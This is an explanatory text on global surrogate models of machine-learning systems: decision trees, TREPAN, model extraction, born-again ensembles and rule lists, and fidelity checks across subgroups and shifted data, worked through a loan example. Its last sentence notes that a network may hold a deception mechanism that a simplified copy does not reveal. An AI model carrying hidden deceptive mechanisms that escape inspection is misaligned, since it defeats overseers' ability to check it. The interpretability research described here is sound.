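For the person with the nine-condition rule, Ribeiro and colleagues suggest a LIME explanation may be preferable. It at least shows which features raise the prediction and which lower it, although readers could still apply those weights to people for whom they are wrong.

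## Building a metamodel of a model's decisions

LIME and Anchors run the source model on altered copies of one input. To build a global metamodel, a researcher runs it on inputs from across a whole dataset and fits one readable model to all of the outputs. The procedure is as follows:

1. Choose the inputs: either the cases in the dataset or new ones drawn from a query distribution.
2. Run the source model f on each input and record the output.
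3. Replace the true answers with these outputs.
4. Choose a family of readable models, such as decision trees or lists of rules.
5. Limit the size of the model, for example to a certain number of rules.
6. Fit a model g from that family to the outputs of f, and measure its fidelity on inputs left out of the fitting.

Training g on the outputs of f instead of the true answers makes g copy the mistakes of f too, as an explanation of f should. It also makes the data easier to learn from. A bank knows who repaid only for loans it has made, but f can label any applicant, including invented ones, so a researcher can create as many labelled examples as time allows. Two applicants with identical details may differ in whether they repay, but if f always returns the same output for the same input, they get the same label, so the labels contain no noise.

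A larger g can match f more closely but is harder to read. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, write this trade-off as

minimise L(g, f) + λR(g), over all g in the chosen family

This is LIME's formula without the proximity weights, and with the size of g written as R instead of Ω. The factor λ sets how much extra disagreement the researcher will accept for a smaller g.

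### A decision tree for the loan model

A decision tree asks about one feature at a time, and each of its end points, or leaves, gives an output. Standard programs such as CART grow a tree greedily. They begin with all the cases in one leaf, choose the question that best separates the outputs, and repeat this in each of the resulting groups. To compare questions, CART can use the Gini impurity of a group:

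1 − sum over outputs y of (share of the group with output y)²

A group's impurity is the chance that two cases drawn from it at random, with replacement, have different outputs. The gain of a question that splits the group in two is the group's impurity minus the average impurity of the two new groups, weighted by their sizes.

The loan model approves 500 of the 1,000 applicants, so the impurity starts at 0.5. Splitting on income gives one group with 90% approvals and one with 10%, each with an impurity of 1 − 0.9² − 0.1² = 0.18, so the gain is 0.32. Splitting on debt gives 700 applicants with an impurity of 0.436 and 300 with 0.153. The weighted average is 0.351, so the gain is 0.15. Customer status has the same gain as debt.

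The first question is therefore about income, and the best tree with two leaves is "approve if high income", which matches f on 900 of the 1,000 applicants. The equally short "approve everyone with low debt" matches on only 750. A question about debt removes all remaining impurity in the high-income group, and a question about customer status does the same in the low-income group. Adding either question raises the number of matches to 950. Adding both gives a four-leaf tree that matches on all 1,000 and is the same as f's two-branch rule.

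If L is the share of applicants on whom g and f disagree and R is the number of leaves, four leaves are best for any λ below 0.05, and two are best for λ between 0.05 and 0.4. A regulator who saw only the two-leaf tree would know the broadest pattern in the bank's decisions, but the tree uses neither debt nor customer status, and it gives the wrong output for applicant B. *ReasonX* reports the fidelity of each leaf. Here it would be 90% for both, so the regulator would at least know that each leaf has exceptions.

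### TREPAN

As a tree grows, fewer cases reach each new leaf. Only 50 of the loan applicants are existing customers with a low income, and in real data the lower questions may be chosen using only a handful of cases. In the mid-1990s, Craven and Shavlik introduced an early solution in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*. Their program, TREPAN, builds a tree from a neural network. When too few cases reach some point in the tree, it generates more and runs the network on them.

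An invented case must match the answers on the path to that point, such as "low income, existing customer". TREPAN draws each feature's value separately, at random from that feature's distribution in the training data, so it ignores correlations between features, as LIME does for tables. In the experiments, it used at least 1,000 cases, real and invented, to choose each question.

TREPAN next expands the leaf n with the largest value of

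reach(n) × (1 − fidelity(n))

where reach(n) is the share of cases that arrive at the leaf. This is the share of all cases on which the tree could still be corrected there. In the two-leaf loan tree, it is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 for either leaf.

TREPAN can also combine several conditions in one question. An m-of-n test lists n conditions, and a case passes if at least m of them are true. TREPAN starts from the best single condition and adds others one at a time, either leaving m unchanged or raising it by one. For the loan model, it could start from "high income", add "low debt" and arrive at "2-of-{high income, low debt}". Approving everyone who passes this test and rejecting everyone else matches f on 950 applicants. A second test for those who fail, "2-of-{low income, existing customer}", completes the rule with only three leaves. However, this tree contains four conditions, while the ordinary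 four-leaf tree contains three questions, so a tree with fewer leaves is not always quicker to read.

TREPAN stops splitting a node when nearly all cases reaching it appear to get the same output from the network. It keeps querying the network until there is less than a 5% chance that the share of such cases is below 95%, much as Anchors does for a rule. Users can also limit the number of tests in the tree, and Craven and Shavlik set the limit at 15. They compared the resulting trees with those from C4.5, a standard program trained on the true answers.

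| Task | Accuracy, network | Accuracy, C4.5 | Accuracy, TREPAN | Fidelity, TREPAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
| Promoters (a type of DNA sequence) | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
| Votes in Congress | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

The TREPAN trees predicted the true answers better than the C4.5 trees on all four tasks, although the difference on promoters was not statistically significant. On protein-coding DNA, the TREPAN trees used 10 tests on average, while the C4.5 trees used 155. So a small tree trained on a good model's outputs can be more accurate than a large tree trained on the original data. The TREPAN trees were less consistent as explanations of the networks. The promoter tree disagreed with its network on one case in seven, and matched the true answers slightly more often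 than it matched the network.

### Drawing new inputs for each leaf

Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, also query the source model on new inputs at each leaf, but they draw those inputs from a distribution that can preserve correlations between features. Their algorithm needs only the outputs of f, so it works for any kind of source model.

It first fits a mixture of K Gaussians, or bell curves, to the training inputs. Each component j of the mixture represents a cluster of cases, with a weight φ_j and, for every feature i, a mean μ_ji and a spread σ_ji. The density of the whole distribution P is

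p(x) = sum over j of φ_j · (product over i of the bell curve with mean μ_ji and spread σ_ji, at x_i)

To draw an input, the program picks a component according to the weights and then draws each feature independently from that component's curves. The features can still be correlated in the mixture as a whole. The loan data is an example, with yes/no probabilities in place of bell curves. Debt and customer status are independent within both the high-income and low-income groups, so a mixture with one component for each group reproduces the dataset exactly. A single component would lose all of the correlations.

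The tree begins as one leaf with the most common output. Let C_N be the list of conditions on the path to a leaf N. For any list of conditions C, the algorithm uses the Gini impurity multiplied by the share of inputs that satisfy C:

H(f, C) = (1 − sum over y of P[f(x) = y given C]²) · P[C]

The gain from splitting leaf N at a threshold t on feature i is

G(i, t) = H(f, C_N) − H(f, C_N and x_i ≤ t) − H(f, C_N and x_i > t)

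Multiplying by P[C] makes gains at different leaves comparable. After the first loan split, for example, the best question in each income group has a gain of 0.5 × 0.18 = 0.09. The algorithm splits the leaf with the highest gain, labels each new leaf with its most common output, and stops when the tree reaches the size limit or no split has any gain.

The probabilities in these formulas are unknown, so the algorithm estimates them from n new inputs at each leaf. A simple way to get inputs that satisfy C_N is to draw from P and discard the draws that don't, as Leo Breiman and Nong Shang did in 1996 for their "born-again trees". Deep in a tree, this method discards nearly every draw. For low-income customers in the loan data, it would already discard 19 draws out of 20.

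Bastani and colleagues draw from the right part of P directly. The conditions on a path reduce to one interval for each feature, from s_i to t_i. Each component gets a new weight proportional to

φ_j · (product over i of [Φ((t_i − μ_ji)/σ_ji) − Φ((s_i − μ_ji)/σ_ji)])

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z. This is the old weight times the share of the component that lies inside the intervals. Suppose a mixture has two equally weighted groups of patients, with mean ages of 30 and 60 and a spread of 10 years in both. On a path with the condition "over 50", 2.3% of the younger group and 84.1% of the older group remain, so the new weights are about 3% and 97%. The program picks a component by these weights and draws each feature from the part of its bell curve inside the interval. Every draw then reaches the leaf.

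### What the convergence theorem guarantees

With unlimited samples, the algorithm would compute every gain exactly and produce what Bastani and colleagues call the exact greedy tree, T*. They prove that, for any ε and δ above zero and a large enough number of samples n, the extracted tree has probability at least 1 − δ of agreeing with T* on at least 1 − ε of the inputs drawn from P. As n grows, the estimated thresholds approach those of T*, so the two trees send fewer inputs to different leaves.

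The theorem assumes that P has a continuous, bounded density that is zero outside a limited range. Cutting off the far tails of the bell curves satisfies the last condition. The theorem also assumes that no two splits tie for the highest gain and no two outputs tie for most common at a leaf. For simplicity, the proof covers only complete trees, which have every node down to a fixed depth.

T* need not be close to f. If the limit is two leaves, T* for the loan data is "approve if high income", which has 90% fidelity, and more samples only make the extracted tree more likely to have that same fidelity. The theorem also gives no formula for the n that a user needs. It rules out errors due to chance in sampling, but not those due to the size limit, greedy growth or a P that poorly resembles the real inputs.

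### How well the extracted trees matched

Bastani and colleagues compared their trees with CART trees on a range of small datasets. They fitted both kinds of tree to the outputs of f, but used only the original training inputs for CART, so the comparison shows what the extra queries add. For classification, they measured fidelity with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of the tree's positive outputs that are also positive for f with the share of f's positive outputs that the tree finds.

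| Dataset | Source model | Fidelity, extracted tree | Fidelity, CART |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | Random forest | 0.957 | 0.945 |
| Breast cancer | Neural network | 0.956 | 0.949 |
| Dermatology | Random forest | 0.970 | 0.967 |
| Dermatology | Neural network | 0.997 | 0.964 |
| Prostate cancer | Random forest | 0.900 | 0.818 |
| Prostate cancer | Neural network | 0.842 | 0.820 |

The extracted tree did better in every row and in six further tests on numerical predictions and control problems. Most of the differences are small. The largest is on the dataset of 97 prostate cancer patients, where extra queries should help most because it is the smallest dataset. However, the gain for the neural network on the same patients was only 0.022.

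A small difference in fidelity can accompany a large difference in performance. In *Interpretability via Model Extraction*, a shorter paper on the same algorithm, Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017) extracted trees from a program that balances a pole on a moving cart. The extracted tree chose the same action as the program in 86.8% of test states, and the CART tree did so in 83.8%. When the trees controlled the cart, the extracted tree earned a reward of 190 out of 200 and the CART tree earned 35.6. Fidelity counts all states equally, and presumably the CART tree was wrong in states where a mistake makes the pole fall.

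The shorter paper also tested whether a tree would expose a known fault. A random forest predicted whether breast cancer would return within 24 months, and its inputs wrongly included the time until the cancer returned. All ten small trees extracted from such forests used that feature, and six used it for their first split.

A feature's absence from a tree is weak evidence that f does not use it. Gender appeared in seven of ten trees extracted from forests that predicted students' grades out of 20. In those seven cases, the average predicted grades of male and female students differed by 0.31 to 0.70 points. In the other three, they still differed by 0.11 to 0.32 points, even though gender did not appear in the trees.

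A tree can also reveal a pattern that holds in only one part of the data. Bastani and colleagues extracted a tree from a random forest that predicted diabetes risk from 384 features. Among patients over 50 with high cholesterol, the tree gave a low risk to those with certain unrelated diagnoses, such as a fungal nail infection. A physician suggested that these patients had probably seen a doctor recently and received advice that lowered their risk. Patients with no such visit may not have known they were in danger. The researchers confirmed that the pattern was present in both the data and the forest. Scores that rank features by their overall influence on the forest didn't reveal it, since none of the diagnoses in that part of the tree was among the top 40. One of these diagnoses, abdominal pain, had a slight positive correlation with high risk among all patients but a negative one in this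 group.

### How the queries change the tree

The first question in the loan tree was about income because the researcher used the 1,000 applicants as inputs. The table gives the gain of each possible first question for this query distribution and two others. In the middle row, a program draws each feature separately, in the same proportions as in the dataset (50% high income, 70% low debt and 30% existing customers).

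| Inputs on which f is run | Gain, income | Gain, debt | Gain, customer status |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 1,000 applicants | 0.32 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Each feature drawn separately | 0.08 | 0.105 | 0.105 |
| The eight combinations equally often | 0 | 0.125 | 0.125 |

Ignoring the correlations alone moves income from first place to last. When all eight combinations are equally common, income has zero gain, just as it had zero weight in the LIME fit that counted every copy equally. A two-leaf tree would then be either "approve if low debt" or "approve if existing customer". Each matches f on 750 of the actual applicants, compared with 900 for "approve if high income". All three trees are still correct results of the same procedure applied to the same model.

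The tie between debt and customer status also breaks an assumption of the convergence theorem. However many inputs the program samples, the first question depends on chance, so two runs can give different trees. More ties occur lower in the tree. With four leaves, every possible tree matches f on seven of the eight combinations, but some match f for 97.5% of the actual applicants and others for only 77.5%, depending on whether the missed combination has 25 applicants or 225. Matching f completely takes six leaves, because after splitting on debt, a greedy program must test both income and customer status on each side of the split.

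A bank's applicants are the natural choice of inputs for describing how the bank treats them. A bank about to lend to a different population would need inputs that resemble the new applicants. Breiman and Shang's original problem already included this choice. *Unboxing Tree Ensembles for interpretability* (2023) restates the problem as finding the tree that best represents f, given a probability distribution over the inputs. Anyone who publishes an extracted tree should therefore report the query distribution along with the tree's fidelity.

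A program that looks further ahead can avoid the part of the trouble caused by greedy growth. Looking two questions ahead is enough to find the four-leaf loan tree, even with equal queries. Vidal and Ferry point out that programs that search for the best possible tree of a given size can also fit surrogates, if they are given the outputs of f instead of the true answers. These searches are slow because building an optimal tree is NP-complete, as Shikuri and Fujisawa (2025) note in *Surrogate Graph Partitioning for Spatial Prediction*, and no known method for such problems is fast in every case. SPLIT, a 2025 method that Vidal and Ferry describe, compromises by searching exhaustively near the top of the tree and growing the rest greedily.

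### Rule lists, rule sets and scores

A rule list is an ordered series of if-then rules in which the first rule that applies gives the output. One for the loan model is "if high income and high debt, reject; else if high income, approve; else if existing customer, approve; else reject". The third rule applies only to existing customers with a low income, because the first two rules cover everyone with a high income. A reader therefore has to keep the earlier rules in mind to understand a later one.

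The rules in a rule set, which some researchers call a decision set, have no order. A simple version approves anyone who satisfies at least one rule. Two rules are enough for the loan model: "high income and low debt" and "low income and existing customer". A reader can understand each rule by itself, and they are the same rules that Anchors found for applicants A and B.

Additive models sum a separate contribution from each feature. The simplest are scoring systems with small whole numbers, which Vidal and Ferry say are common in credit scoring and healthcare. A scoring system for the loan model could give two points for low debt, one for high income and one for being an existing customer, and approve applicants with three or more points. This is a whole-number version of the linear fit from LIME's explanation of applicant A, so its fidelity is again 97.5%, with errors only on the 25 applicants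 like B.

No choice of points can do better. Applicants A and B have between them one high income, one low debt and one customer account. A high-income customer with high debt and a low-income non-customer with low debt also have one of each between them, so the two pairs must have the same total score. But f approves both people in the first pair and rejects both in the second, so any cut-off gets at least one of the four wrong. The scoring system has higher fidelity than the two-leaf or three-leaf tree but, like LIME's explanation of A, it wrongly makes customer status appear to matter for everyone.

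Bastani and colleagues found that their trees had higher fidelity than rule lists on the diabetes and pole-balancing problems, and higher fidelity than decision sets on pole-balancing. The decision-set program could not handle the hundreds of features in the diabetes data. Participants in their user study answered questions about the trees at least as accurately as questions about the rule lists and decision sets. The fidelity comparison somewhat favours trees, because the other two programs required numerical features to be split into ranges. For the pole-balancing problem, this turned 4 features into 28 and probably made overfitting more likely.

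Some source models need a more specialised metamodel. Shikuri and Fujisawa designed one for insurers, who often manage risk by area and can't easily use a separate prediction for every location. It divides a map into connected segments and gives each location the average of the source model's predictions in its segment. The best division has the smallest total squared difference from the original predictions. Finding it takes too long when there are many locations, so they first merge nearby ones. They prove that merging increases the final error by at most twice the error from replacing each location's prediction with the average of its merged group.

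All of these forms work less well when the source model is large. Zhou and Hu (2023), in *Evolutionary Approaches to Explainable Machine Learning*, warn that a readable proxy for a sufficiently complex model will either approximate it poorly or become too large to read. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos found that, even for local surrogates, the fidelity of ordinary trees levelled off or fell once the neural network had more than two or three layers. They attribute this to the trees' inability to follow curved boundaries with splits on single features. A global tree has to follow such boundaries everywhere. Language models add another difficulty because a text has no short list of features to test, which is why J-Miner builds its rules from readings of the network's activations.

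### Reproducing a model exactly

A single tree can match f on every possible input if f is a tree ensemble, such as a random forest or boosted trees. An ensemble combines the outputs of many trees, for instance by a vote. *Born-Again Tree Ensembles* (Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer, 2020) gives an algorithm that turns an ensemble into the smallest single tree with identical outputs.

The thresholds in the ensemble's trees cut the space of inputs into box-shaped cells, and the output is constant inside each cell. The algorithm works with regions, which are boxes made up of one or more cells. If all cells in a region have the same output, the region needs a tree of depth 0. Otherwise the minimum depth is

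1 + the smallest value, over all possible splits, of the greater depth needed by the two parts

The loan model has eight cells. Splitting on income leaves two parts that need one more question each, so the total depth is 2. Splitting on debt leaves parts that need two more questions, so the total depth is 3. The algorithm therefore starts with income and finds the four-leaf tree. It doesn't use a query distribution, because the tree has to be right in every cell.

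The number of cells makes the problem difficult. An ensemble with ten features and 20 thresholds on each has 21¹⁰ cells, or about 17 trillion. Vidal and colleagues reduce the computation by storing the result for each region and by using the fact that part of a region never needs a deeper tree than the whole. They prove that the problem is NP-hard, as is even checking whether a given tree matches the ensemble everywhere. Testing sampled inputs can't prove a match, because the tree and the ensemble might disagree in just one cell. The algorithm still found provably smallest trees for many datasets of practical interest.

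The smallest exact tree can still be too big to read. In the worst case, its depth is the sum of the depths of all trees in the ensemble, although Vidal and colleagues found that it was generally much lower. Many of its leaves may also cover combinations of features that no real case has. *Unboxing Tree Ensembles for interpretability* reports that born-again trees contain many regions that contribute nothing to classifying the actual data. A metamodel usually cannot reproduce a neural network exactly.

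Vidal and Ferry connect exact surrogates to computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's argument that an approximate surrogate adds another layer of opacity and possible error to the model it explains. An exact tree avoids the error, but whether it reduces the opacity depends on its size. Recently, researchers have often accepted a less readable result to guarantee that it matches the original model exactly. In a method the survey describes, Emine and colleagues (2025) keep the ensemble but remove as many of its trees as they can and reweight the rest. Their program searches for an input on which the smaller ensemble's output differs from the original's, corrects the weights, and repeats until no such input exists.

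Two methods from 2026 in the same survey shrink ensembles further by no longer guaranteeing identical outputs on every input. Yajima and Matsui require identical outputs only on inputs that resemble the data, and Akkerman and colleagues only where the original ensemble is also confident. Users of either method have to decide which inputs matter, which they don't need to do when the outputs match on every input.

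## Checking that the metamodel behaves like the model

The two-leaf loan tree, "approve if high income", matches f on 90% of applicants, but a regulator would need to know more before relying on it. A researcher can measure a metamodel's fidelity on inputs left out of the fitting and compare it with the fidelity of a constant guess. The researcher can also measure fidelity within subgroups, on the cases f gets wrong and on data unlike the original, then refit the metamodel to see whether it changes. Each check can expose a fault that the earlier ones miss.

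### New inputs and a constant guess

A metamodel can match f on every input used to fit it and do worse on others. Suppose a researcher fits a tree to 20 loan applicants. Low-income existing customers make up 5% of applicants, and high-income applicants with high debt another 5%, so the sample has a 12% chance of containing neither group. The rule "approve if high income" would then match f on all 20, although its fidelity on the whole dataset is 90%.

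Bastani and colleagues therefore measured fidelity on held-out test inputs and reported the median over 20 random divisions of the data. On a single test set of 200 applicants, a metamodel with a true fidelity of 90% would usually score between 86% and 94%. In *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) used half of each dataset to train the source model, 30% to fit explanations, 10% to tune them and 10% to test them. The test cases are new to both models, which matters because a source model may behave differently on its own training data.

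High fidelity on new inputs still means little if f nearly always gives the same output. The simplest comparison is a constant guess, which gives every input f's most common output. For the loan model this has 50% fidelity, so the two-leaf tree makes only a fifth as many errors. But if a bank's model approved 97% of applicants, "approve everyone" would have 97% fidelity and explain nothing. Balagopalan and colleagues came across a similar case with a neural network that predicts whether law students will pass the bar exam. They retrained it to predict a pass about equally often for each racial group, and once the difference was down to about 1%, it predicted a pass for over 99% of students.

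For numerical outputs, R² already includes the comparison:

R² = 1 − (average of (f(x) − g(x))²) / (variance of f(x))

Eshbaugh trained a network on noisy values of x·sin(x) for x between −4 and 4, then fitted a straight line to the network's outputs. The network predicted the data with an R² of 0.98, but the line predicted the network's outputs with an R² of −0.01, no better than always guessing their average, which gives an R² of 0.

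### Fidelity within groups

A metamodel can beat the constant guess easily and still fail completely for some people. The table breaks down the fidelity of the two-leaf loan tree.

| Group | Applicants | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| High income | 500 | 90% |
| Low income | 500 | 90% |
| Low debt | 700 | 96% |
| High debt | 300 | 75% |
| Existing customer | 300 | 75% |
| Not an existing customer | 700 | 96% |
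| High income and high debt | 50 | 0% |
| Low income and existing customer | 50 | 0% |

The tree is wrong about everyone in the last two groups and right about everyone else. Comparing income groups doesn't reveal the problem, and comparing debt or customer groups reveals only part of it. A researcher has to combine two features to find the groups with 0% fidelity. With many features there are too many combinations to check, and most contain too few cases. Balagopalan and colleagues left out combined groups, such as women of one race, because they had too little data.

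This happens because each leaf gives the output most common among its applicants, so the minority in each leaf gets the wrong output. *Context-Adaptive Inference* describes the same tendency in models generally, where the fit favours a subpopulation that dominates the data.

Balagopalan and colleagues defined two measures of unequal fidelity:

- maximum gap from average = overall fidelity minus the fidelity of the worst group
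- mean gap between groups = the average difference in fidelity over all pairs of groups

For customer status in the loan data, the maximum gap from average is 90 − 75 = 15 percentage points, and the gap between the two groups is 21 points.

They then measured these gaps on four datasets. The table gives the maximum gap from average, in percentage points, when the source model was a neural network. The additive model and the tree are global metamodels.

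| Prediction | Groups compared | LIME | Additive model | Tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | Two sexes | 6.9 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Passing the bar exam | Five racial groups | 21.4 | 13.5 | 11.5 |
| Death in intensive care | Two sexes | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Reoffending | Two racial groups | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

The gaps were large for the bar exam and mostly small elsewhere, so a researcher can't assume whether a gap exists. They were nearly always smaller when the source model was a logistic regression, which is easier for a simple metamodel to copy.

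The group with the worst explanations was not always the smallest. In the income data, LIME's fidelity differed by 20.6 points between the sexes, but the worse group was only 6.9 points below the average. That group must therefore have made up about two-thirds of the cases.

The size of a gap between groups also depends on how agreement is measured. For a logistic regression that predicted death in intensive care, the share of outputs that the tree matched differed by 1.2 points between men and women, but its AUROC differed by 8.1 points. AUROC here is the chance that the tree ranks a random case that f classifies as positive above a random case that f classifies as negative. Outcomes in this dataset are very unbalanced, so a metamodel can match most outputs without ranking patients well.

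Balagopalan and colleagues reduced the gaps, but not reliably. Repeating cases from smaller groups before fitting the tree did not help much overall, and in one setting it made the gap much larger. Using a less biased source model for the bar exam cut the tree's mean gap in matching outputs from 7.4 points to 0.8, but the gap in AUROC was 7.0 points, compared with 5.8 for the original network.

A metamodel with equal fidelity in every group can still misrepresent how f treats them. The loan model approves 90% of high-income applicants and 10% of low-income ones, a gap of 80 points. The two-leaf tree has 90% fidelity in both groups, but it approves 100% and 0%, a gap of 100 points. It wrongly approves 10% of the high-income group and wrongly rejects 10% of the low-income group. Balagopalan and colleagues prove that the metamodel's approval gap minus the source model's always equals the difference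 between the groups' average errors, counting a wrong approval as +1 and a wrong rejection as −1. Here that is 0.1 − (−0.1) = 0.2, or 20 points. Anyone using a metamodel to judge fairness should therefore check the direction of its errors as well as their number.

Later papers also look for differences in explanation quality between groups. *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation* (2024) uses the same two gap measures. *Gender Bias in Explainability* (2025) uses pairs of sentences that differ only in gendered words, and considers whether explanations for one gender are less faithful, more complex or more sensitive to small changes. The review *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes a "double jeopardy" in medicine, in which the groups most exposed to discriminatory predictions also get the least reliable explanations.

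How much this harms actual decisions is less clear. Balagopalan and colleagues simulated a law school admissions officer who relies on a model and its explanations, and found that larger fidelity gaps led to larger gaps in the accuracy of the officer's decisions. But they based the officer's responses to explanations on a study of a different task, and they say studies with real users are still necessary.

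### Cases the source model gets wrong

Subgroup checks find failures only in the groups somebody thought to examine. If the true answers are available, a researcher can also test the metamodel on all the cases f gets wrong, regardless of their features.

Suppose the loan model is wrong about 100 of the 1,000 applicants, and these are the two groups of 50 on which the two-leaf tree disagrees with it. The tree would then predict repayment perfectly, and its fidelity would still be 90%. But its fidelity on the model's mistakes would be 0%, so a bank could not use the tree to find out what was wrong with its model. If the 100 mistakes were instead among the other 900 applicants, the tree would reproduce all of them, and its overall fidelity would still be 90%.

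A bank could run this check on people f wrongly approved, but usually not on people f wrongly rejected, because they never got a loan to repay.

A metamodel can also match the source model's outputs closely and still predict the true values less accurately than the source model does. Eshbaugh trained a network to predict medical insurance costs, and its R² against the true costs was 0.87. A linear model trained on the same data reached 0.78. A linear surrogate of the network had an R² of 0.92 against the network's outputs but only 0.67 against the true costs.

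### Inputs unlike the dataset

The earlier checks all use inputs from the original dataset, but a source model often runs on a different population later. If all eight kinds of loan applicant became equally common, the two-leaf tree's fidelity would fall from 90% to 50%, no better than a constant guess, even though neither f nor the tree had changed. This drop is predictable from the subgroup table, because the groups with 0% fidelity would make up half of the applicants. Subgroup checks can't measure fidelity on kinds of input that are absent from the dataset.

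In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested simplified versions of networks on such inputs. They trained small Transformers, the type of network used in language models, to complete sequences of nested brackets. To choose the right closing bracket, the network has to find the last bracket still open, which may be any of 20 types. It uses lists of numbers called keys and queries to determine which earlier brackets influence the prediction. The researchers reduced these lists to a few dimensions and checked whether the simplified network still made the same predictions.

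With just four dimensions, the simplified network reached nearly 100% agreement with the original on test sequences whose bracket patterns had occurred in training. On new patterns, the original was still almost always right, but the simplified network often gave different answers, so anyone who studied only the simplified network would have underestimated how well the original handled new patterns.

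In a different simplification, only the most relevant earlier bracket could influence each prediction. This version matched the original on new patterns, but did slightly better than the original when brackets were nested more deeply than in training. So a metamodel can behave like the model on one kind of unfamiliar data but not on another.

Friedman and colleagues also compared the mistakes of a simplified version with eight dimensions to those of the original network. The mistakes were similar at shallow depths but diverged at depths above ten, the maximum in training, so the simplified version could help to explain the network's mistakes on familiar inputs but not on unfamiliar ones. In a more realistic test, they trained networks to predict the next character in Java programs. Simplified versions agreed with these networks less often on other programming languages than on Java, but agreement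 did not clearly drop on Java code with deeper nesting. When the next word repeated an earlier one, simplifying a single component cut agreement to 75% on Java and to as little as 61% on the other languages. All of these networks were small, and the researchers simplified only one component at a time.

Ordinary surrogates can have the same problem. Eshbaugh trained a network to predict Californian house prices, using only homes in the middle 80% of the income range, and fitted a linear surrogate to the network. The surrogate's R² against the network was about 0.65 on new homes in that range but 0.289 for the lowest-income tenth. Some of the fall might come from R² itself, which is lower for the same errors when the network's outputs vary less.

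For the highest-income tenth, fidelity (R²) stayed at about 0.65, but the network's typical error rose from 0.519 to 0.927, and the surrogate predicted the prices better than the network did. So steady fidelity on new data is no evidence that the source model still works there. But measuring fidelity requires only the outputs of f, so a bank can repeat this check on each month's applicants without waiting to see who repays.

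### Fitting the metamodel again

A tree may pass all of these checks even if its particular splits are due to chance. To test for this, a researcher can fit the metamodel several times and compare the results. Bastani and colleagues extracted ten trees from their forest for diabetes risk, using new random inputs each time. For every pair of trees, they calculated the share of corresponding nodes with the same feature and threshold, then averaged the shares. With 2,000 sampled inputs, the average was 0.52 for their method and 0.22 for the born-again method of Breiman and Shang. With 20,000, the averages were 0.67 and 0.25, respectively.

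Bastani and colleagues' trees were more stable because their method gets enough inputs even at the deepest nodes. But with 20,000 inputs, a third of the nodes still differed on average, so readers shouldn't put much weight on any one question in a single tree. The measure is strict. It counts splits at ages 50 and 51 as different, and two trees with the same questions in a different order can score badly even if their outputs are identical, so it is useful to compare the trees' outputs too.

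Refitting can reveal metamodels that are equally faithful but support opposite conclusions. Two of the three-leaf trees for the loan model are:

- Approve high-income applicants with low debt, and reject everyone else.
- Approve all high-income applicants and all existing customers, and reject everyone else.

Both trees match f on 950 applicants. A regulator with the first tree would conclude that debt matters and customer status doesn't, while one with the second would conclude the reverse. Each tree differs from f on a different 50 applicants, so the two trees disagree on 100. Two metamodels with 95% fidelity can disagree on up to 10% of cases, and those may be the cases somebody is asking about.

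Vidal and Ferry describe the same situation for ordinary predictive models, where several models often predict almost equally well while relying on different features. Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect. A cautious researcher can limit the report to what the equally good metamodels have in common, which here is the first question, about income. The researcher can also allow a larger tree. With four leaves, the loan tree includes both debt and customer status.

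### Fidelity and size

A larger metamodel can correct such errors, but Islam, Eberle and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Approaches*, note that a decision tree usually becomes harder to interpret as it gains nodes or depth. The table shows the fidelity of several metamodels of the loan model. The last column shows what their fidelity would be if all eight kinds of applicant were equally common.

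| Metamodel | All applicants | Low income, existing customer | High income, high debt | Equal mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everyone | 50% | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Tree with two leaves | 90% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Three leaves, income and debt | 95% | 0% | 100% | 75% |
| Three leaves, income and customer status | 95% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Scoring system | 97.5% | 50% | 100% | 87.5% |
| Tree with four leaves | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

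Adding the third leaf raises overall fidelity by only five points, but it raises fidelity for one of the neglected groups from 0% to 100%. Balagopalan and colleagues found that LIME explanations with fewer features had larger fidelity gaps between groups, and that the same could happen with sparse trees. A researcher who shortens a metamodel should therefore check which group loses fidelity.

*Faithful and Plausible Explanations of Medical Code Predictions* (2021) fitted 8,922 metamodels, one for each medical code that a neural network could assign. It warns that a metamodel that is too complex may no longer give plausible explanations. But simplicity can be falsely reassuring. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* describes research in which students judged simplified decision trees to be fairer than complex models, even when the underlying decisions were equally biased.

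### Rudin's objection

Some researchers think that no amount of checking makes a metamodel acceptable for important decisions. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives the best-known argument for this view, and Rudin published the final version in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2019. One part of the argument is about errors:

1. An explanation that matched the source model completely could replace it, so nobody would need the source model.
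2. Any other explanation is wrong for some inputs.
3. A user can't know for certain whether the explanation is right in a given case.
4. The user therefore can't trust the explanation, or the source model that it is meant to explain.

Rudin considers an explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time, as the two-leaf loan tree does. Rudin argues that if a tenth of the explanations are wrong, one cannot trust them. Balagopalan and colleagues add that the errors may fall mostly on particular groups.

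Rudin also argues that a metamodel can use entirely different features from the source model, even if their outputs match almost perfectly. Her example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race had an effect after allowing for age and criminal history, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be non-linear in its inputs and may not depend on race except through its correlation with age and criminal history. If so, a linear model could give race a weight simply because it can't capture the non-linear relationship. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internals of neural networks, raises a similar concern about simplified copies of these internals. The original network may have a mechanism for deception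 even if researchers find none in the copy.

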